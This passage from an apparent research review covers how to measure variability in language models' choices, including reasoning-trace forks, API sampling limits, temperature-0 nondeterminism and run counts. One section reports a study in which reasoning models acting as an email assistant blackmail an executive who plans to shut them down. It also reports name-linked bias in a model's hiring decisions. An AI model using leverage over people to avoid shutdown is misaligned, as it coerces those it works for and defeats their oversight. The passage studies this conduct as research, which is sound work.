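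Some reasoning traces go wrong only near the end. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) cut traces on competition maths problems at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and had each of seven models finish its own traces from every cut. The answers from successive cuts often settled early when the model was right and often fluctuated when it was wrong. In some cases, most cuts led to the correct answer even though the original trace ended in a wrong one.

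Taking the most common answer across the cuts raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on one set of problems and 10 on another. However, each continuation could add up to 8,192 new tokens, the same limit that applied to the whole original response, so some of the gain may come from having extra tokens to finish.

### Early commitment and late forks

Early commitment makes repeated runs agree only if the traces commit to the same answer. On a maths problem that a model can solve, most traces probably commit to the correct answer, so early commitment and agreement will tend to occur together. There is no such reason to expect agreement when the model chooses between two equally attractive options.

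Late forks are a more reliable sign of disagreement. Let R_k be the first k tokens of a trace and A the final answer. The theorem behind the entropy split gives

H(A) ≥ H(A|R_k)

so the average uncertainty that remains after k tokens cannot exceed the uncertainty across complete runs. Suppose a researcher resamples a two-option choice near the end of many traces and still finds an average entropy of 0.5 bits. H(A) must then be at least 0.5 bits, which means that two runs agree at most about 80% of the time. The traces must be a random sample, because a single trace with a late fork may be unusual. The answers must also be resampled rather than forced.

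The first k tokens account for H(A) − H(A|R_k) of the answer's entropy. Plotting this difference against k would show where in the text run-to-run variability arises. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues had only one trace per question, so they could estimate this curve only as an average over many questions.

### Where traces diverge

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that change the outcome. They started from one response by GPT-3.5, swapped in the likely alternatives at each position, and let the model continue many times after each swap. They call a token a forking token if replacing it greatly changes the distribution of outcomes. They found many forking tokens across seven tasks, including some punctuation marks and spaces.

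The HotpotQA dataset contains questions that require combining several facts. For one of them, the most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until token 34 of the greedy response. The answer distribution then collapsed to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Much as in the cost-and-safety example, greedy decoding gave an answer that was not the most likely one before the fork.

These distributions only approximate choice rates, because Bigelow and colleagues weighted each sampled continuation by its probability. This counts the probability twice, as in the weighted votes on maths problems. A few very probable continuations could dominate the result and make a fork look sharper than it is.

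Resampling at every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use token entropy to guess where the reasoning could fork. According to Papamichalis and Ruane, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Shenzhi Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that about 20% of the tokens in reasoning traces have high entropy. Most of these are connectives such as "wait" and "thus", and reinforcement learning on the high-entropy tokens alone worked as well as training on all tokens. Jiang and colleagues also found words such as "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "check" in the stretches with the highest entropy. But in their truncation test, the text after the last such stretch rarely affected whether the answer was right.

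Much of the entropy at a token can come from the choice of wording. To measure how much, Papamichalis and Ruane listed 71 connectives, together with formatting tokens, and treated all other tokens as content. They tested models of up to 3 billion parameters and examined the fifth of positions with the highest entropy. In models trained on maths or on the output of a larger reasoning model, connectives and formatting drove the entropy at 26% to 41% of these positions, compared with 0% to 3% in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models.

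Ranking positions by content entropy alone can therefore select different parts of the text than ranking by total entropy. When a small DeepSeek reasoning model wrote its own traces for grade-school maths problems, only 57% of the positions in the top fifth by total entropy were also in the top fifth by content entropy. For a small Qwen2.5 base model, the figure was 16%, below the 20% expected by chance.

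The choice of connective can still matter. In the small DeepSeek model, it carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token, so the model tends to continue differently after "wait" than after "thus". This measure covers only the next content token, so a researcher would have to resample complete continuations after each connective to find out whether the answer changes too.

### Opposite answers from similar text

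If the trace determines the choice, traces that end in opposite answers should differ somewhere. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that the difference can be very small. The experiment tested eight models, two of them with thinking both on and off, using documents that contradicted facts they might have learned in training. One prompt contained the model's own earlier answer, followed by a document with a false answer. Another presented the same false claim but told the model to rely on its own knowledge.

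On the 100 more obscure questions, models accepted the false claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other in 71 cases. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and used a separate program to compare the meaning of the two reasoning texts. Their average similarity was 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs that ended in the same answer and 0.140 for texts about different questions. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning was reliably less similar when its answer changed, but no model had more than 13 pairs with different answers.

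In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same three facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki under both prompts, but it accepted the false claim that he was a politician under one and rejected it under the other.

The trace may still influence the decision, because one sentence can be decisive. In the first Seki trace, the model suggests that a politician might share his name, while in the second it notes that the claim does not fit what it knows. A similarity score for the whole text gives little weight to such a sentence.

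The similarity scores show that two traces can look almost the same to a reader and still end in opposite choices. Because the traces came from different prompts, the scores do not measure how often repeated runs of one prompt disagree. The instruction may also have determined the answer regardless of the trace. Pasting each trace into the other prompt and resampling only the answer would separate the two effects.

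### Hiring and blackmail decisions

Most of this evidence comes from questions with correct answers, where a reasoning trace may settle on an answer because the model has found the solution. The closest evidence about preferences comes from Macar and colleagues, who also resampled decisions about hiring and blackmail.

In the hiring experiment, Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to invite the candidate to an interview. Macar and colleagues chose eight prompts on which the answer varied; the model said yes 46.3% of the time on average. Two runs of the same prompt would agree about 55% of the time. For each résumé and each version of the candidate's name, they generated 500 traces, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate their effects.

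Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified pushed the decision strongly towards no. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a no in 99% of cases but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Changing the candidate's name from stereotypically White and male to stereotypically Black and female changed which sentences appeared. In a regression, these differences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. This suggests that much of the effect passes through the trace, although a regression is weaker evidence than resampling.

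In the blackmail scenario, four reasoning models acted as an email assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Macar and colleagues took 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail and had the model continue 100 times from each sentence. Models often restate a removed idea, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace.

Removing sentences about self-preservation hardly changed the outcome. The average KL divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, which means the probability of any outcome changed by at most about four percentage points on average. Removing sentences that formed a plan had larger effects.

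They also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces usually had little effect. Sentences that the model had generated at that point in the trace had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. An experimenter who pastes text from elsewhere into a trace and sees no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the reasoning does not influence the choice.

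## What deployed systems allow, and how variability can still be measured

A researcher using an open-weight model can set the temperature, read every logit and cut a reasoning trace at any point. Many leading models are available only through an API, which lets a program send requests to a provider's servers. Providers have removed several of these controls from their reasoning models.

### Sampling controls when reasoning is on

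The table shows what four groups of models allowed in late 2026.

| Models | Can reasoning be turned off? | Can the temperature be changed? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | No |

The rows on GPT-6 follow OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* as of 25 November 2026. Developers must remove temperature, top-p and any request for token probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so researchers can never read these models' label probabilities. OpenAI already had this rule for GPT-5.2, its flagship model of December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the original GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions return an error if a request includes any of these parameters. GPT-5 mini accepts only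 a temperature of 1, according to an error message that a developer posted in the forum thread *GPT-5 models*.

Anthropic restricts temperature and reasoning separately. As of 25 November 2026, its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k for Fable 5.2 and 5.1 because some values cause an error. According to LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to many providers, any temperature or top-p other than the default causes an error with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Thinking*, as of the same date, listed Opus 5.5 and every Fable model as unable to run without reasoning. Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 could run without it, except at the two highest effort levels.

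Claude users could previously regain control of the temperature by turning reasoning off. As of January 2026, Amazon Web Services' *Extended thinking* lists temperature changes as incompatible with Claude's thinking mode, but only while that mode is on. Opus 4.7 no longer has a temperature setting in either mode. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, ignores the setting for this model. A researcher could therefore request temperature 0 through OpenRouter, receive no error, and publish results from ordinary sampling as "temperature 0".

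Google has been more permissive in at least one case, allowing Madur to run Gemini 3 Flash at temperature 0 with reasoning on. As of December 2025, Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* also listed an option to return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step.

Access to the reasoning text is also limited. Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning, only a summary written by a different model or, by default on recent models, an empty block. Fable 5.2 also rejects requests in which the user has written the start of the answer. Experiments that cut a reasoning trace at successive points and force or resample an answer therefore need models that expose their traces, in practice mostly open-weight ones.

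### Comparing an older model with a newer one

These restrictions can make two models with the same preferences look different. Suppose a researcher tested an older model at temperature 0 and now tests its successor, whose temperature is fixed at 1. Both models answer with a single letter and favour A by a logit gap of 0.85 nats. The older model picks A in every run and the newer one picks it in 70% of runs, so the preference seems weaker even though the gap is the same.

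The error can also reverse a comparison between models. An older model with a gap of 0.1 nats picks A every time at temperature 0, while a newer model with a gap of 3 nats picks A in 95% of runs at temperature 1. The newer model looks less decisive, although its gap is 30 times as large. Utilities estimated from these choice rates will have the same distortion.

Since the newer model's temperature is fixed, researchers can match it by rerunning the older model at the newer one's default. This removes the difference in temperature but not in reasoning. For example, a researcher tracking OpenAI's Sol models with reasoning off can test GPT-6 Sol but not GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI recommends replacing "none" with "low" effort, which adds a reasoning trace to the newer model's side of every comparison across that upgrade.

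Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Fable 5.2 to high, so the models will reason different amounts on identical requests that leave the setting out. Claude's reasoning is also adaptive, meaning the model may skip it for a simple request. A prompt that asks for "A" or "B" could therefore produce a mixture of direct and reasoned answers under one setting, and a researcher who doesn't check each response for a reasoning block would pool the two kinds.

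### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so identical logits always give identical text. On a shared server, however, the logits can differ slightly between runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

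Computing each logit takes many additions. Servers process requests from many users together in a batch, and the software may split up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, attribute this explanation to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Each low-level routine can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't see or control which other requests are in their batch, so the same prompt can produce different logits a minute later.

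Thinking Machines Lab's fix is to rewrite these routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The outputs are then identical to the last bit, but computing them takes longer. Only the server's operator can install this fix. A fixed seed is no substitute, because it controls only the decoder's random numbers. Hydari and Iqbal list other causes of variation that a seed usually cannot remove in a managed service, such as routing between machines and changes of model version. As of July 2026, Google Cloud promised only a "best effort" to repeat a response when the user fixes the seed.

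The effect can change benchmark results. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) reports that Atil and colleagues (2025) found accuracy differences of up to 15%, the maximum across models and tasks, between runs with identical inputs and deterministic settings. Joshi and colleagues report from the same line of work that final answers, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test, often vary much less than the wording around them.

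### How one token can change the final choice

Rounding changes the output only when two tokens are almost tied. In an invented example from Joshi and colleagues, a model completing a recipe gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny change in the logits puts "butter" first, and the rest of the text may then differ.

Such a flip can occur at any of the thousands of tokens in a reasoning trace, but at only one in a single-letter answer. Suppose each token has a 1 in 5,000 chance of flipping. A one-token answer would then change in 0.02% of runs, while a 2,000-token trace would diverge somewhere in about 33% of them.

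Many divergences will leave the answer unchanged, but an early one can reverse it. In a variant of the cost-and-safety example, the model has a 50.01% probability of starting its reasoning with cost and a 49.99% probability of starting with safety. After cost, it gives A a probability of 55%, and after safety, it gives B a probability of 95%. Greedy decoding normally starts with cost and ends with A, but if rounding puts safety ahead, it ends with B. The gap between the final letters is 0.2 nats after cost and 2.9 nats after safety. Neither gap is close to a numerical tie, so the logits at the end of either run would not show how fragile the choice was.

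Messina and Scotta propose summarizing this hidden noise as a "background temperature", the temperature at which a stable reference system would vary as much as the tested system does at a nominal 0. Their protocol uses at least 50 runs per prompt under different server conditions. In a pilot, they sent 200 TruthfulQA questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano at temperature 0 and measured how often its answers matched exactly. They compared these rates with those of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, at temperatures from 0 to 1.

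A single number is convenient, but it depends on the reference model. A reference model with large logit gaps needs a higher temperature to produce the same variation, so the same server could score differently with each one. Messina and Scotta suggest averaging over several reference models, which reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it.

Joshi and colleagues object to the goal of deterministic output because a single greedy answer hides the distribution that a language model represents. They report that tests based on one such answer miss failures that appear under repeated sampling and rewording. This is a good argument against evaluating models only at temperature 0. It is a weak argument against Thinking Machines Lab's fix, because a server with reproducible arithmetic can still sample at temperature 1 with a different seed for each run. The researcher can then sample from the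 whole distribution and reproduce any individual run.

### How many runs are enough

If a model chooses an option at a true rate of p, the rate estimated from n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives this error in percentage points for three values of p. For runs that all give the same answer, the last column gives the highest rate, at 95% confidence, at which the model could still choose the other option.

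| Runs | Error at 50% | Error at 70% | Error at 90% | Highest minority rate if all answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.5% |

With ten runs, a 70/30 choice is hard to distinguish from an even one. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

The last column needs a separate calculation because the formula gives a standard error of zero when the observed rate is 100%. If the model chooses the minority option with probability q, the probability that it never does so in n runs is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.259 for ten runs. A model that gives ten identical answers could still choose differently about one time in four.

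Comparing two settings takes more runs than estimating one rate. Suppose a model picks A in 70% of runs with reasoning off and 80% with reasoning on. A researcher needs about 290 runs in each setting for an 80% chance of finding the difference significant at the usual 5% level.

More runs of one prompt do not replace more prompts, because they only give a more precise answer about that prompt. Suppose that across all reasonable wordings of a question, a model picks A 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 25 points between wordings. A researcher who can afford 1,000 runs could divide them in these ways:

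| Design | Standard error of the average choice rate |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1,000 runs | 25.0 points |
| 5 wordings, 200 runs each | 11.3 points |
| 20 wordings, 50 runs each | 5.7 points |
| 100 wordings, 10 runs each | 2.8 points |

The squared error is s²/m + w/(mn), where m is the number of wordings, n is the number of runs per wording, s is the standard deviation between wordings and w is the average variance within a wording. Extra runs per wording shrink only the second term, which is already tiny in the first row.

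Two runs each of many prompts are enough to estimate average run-to-run agreement without bias, but not to identify which prompts produce the variation. For that, 50 runs per prompt is a reasonable minimum. The cost is often modest. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, running each of 20 prompts 50 times in each of two option orders, at 1,000 output tokens per run, costs about $80.

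### A procedure for separating the sources

The measurements below work best on a single set of prompts that includes some close choices, because decisions where the model strongly favors one option will look repeatable under almost any setting.

Where the provider allows it, the first step is to read the probabilities of the option labels with reasoning off, adding together the probabilities of each label's different token forms. A single request then gives the logit gap, which hundreds of repeated choices would estimate only roughly. The gap does not show what the model would choose after reasoning.

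The second step is to repeat each prompt at the default temperature with reasoning off and compare how often the model picks each label with that label's probability. This checks the decoder as well as the model. If the label probability of A is 70% but the model picks A in 84% of 200 runs, the effective temperature is about 0.5 or the software has excluded some tokens. If the counts match the probabilities, ordinary sampling at temperature 1 explains the variability of the direct answer. Neither result shows whether the gap between the options' probabilities reflects a strong preference or sharpening by post-training. Distinguishing the two would require the base model, which providers of closed models rarely release.

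The researcher then runs the same prompts the same number of times with reasoning on. Comparing the two sets of counts shows the net effect of reasoning on repeatability and on the typical answer, but not where in the trace runs diverge. With an open-weight model, the researcher can also resample answers from saved traces to measure how much the answer still varies once the trace is fixed. Alternating between reasoning on and off throughout the experiment prevents a change in server load or model version from affecting only one setting.

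If a model cannot run without reasoning, the nearest alternative is to compare effort levels. This measures the effect of more reasoning, which may differ from the effect of having any at all. Asking for an immediate answer in the prompt does not reliably prevent reasoning. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 still reasoned at medium effort or above when given such an instruction, although Fable 5.1 usually followed it.

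Every prompt should appear in both option orders, with separate counts for each, to detect position bias. If "A" always labels the first option, swapping the options cannot distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter "A", so a full test also swaps the labels, giving four arrangements. A choice that stays the same across all four may still change when the question is reworded.

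Asking a model to predict its own choice rates takes few requests and works on every model. However, the predicted rates often differ from the rates measured by sampling, so the prediction cannot replace counting the model's choices over repeated samples.

Researchers should spread runs over several days to include the variation that ordinary users would experience. Messina and Scotta suggest long, repeated operation to sample server conditions that an outsider cannot control. A hundred requests sent in one quiet minute may be processed in similar batches and produce outputs that agree more than those from requests sent across a week. A longer experiment is also more likely to span an unannounced model update, so researchers should record the date of each run and compare early runs with late ones.

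The published settings should include the exact model version, the service that forwarded the requests, the temperature requested and whether the provider applied it, any truncation, and the effort level. They should also include reasoning length, which can differ by a factor of 80 between models. Anthropic bills for all reasoning tokens even when it hides the text, so when the answer is a single letter, the billed output closely approximates the reasoning length. A median and range for each setting would show whether "reasoning on" meant thirty tokens or three thousand, though two traces of equal length can contain opposite arguments.

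Unfinished runs also need to be counted. Reasoning tokens use up the same output limit as the answer, so a run with a low limit can end before the model chooses an option. If the reasoning that leads to B tends to be longer, the limit removes a larger share of the B answers. Suppose a model would choose A in 60% of runs and B in 40% without a limit, and the limit cuts off a quarter of the B runs but none of the A runs. A would then make up 67% of the completed answers.
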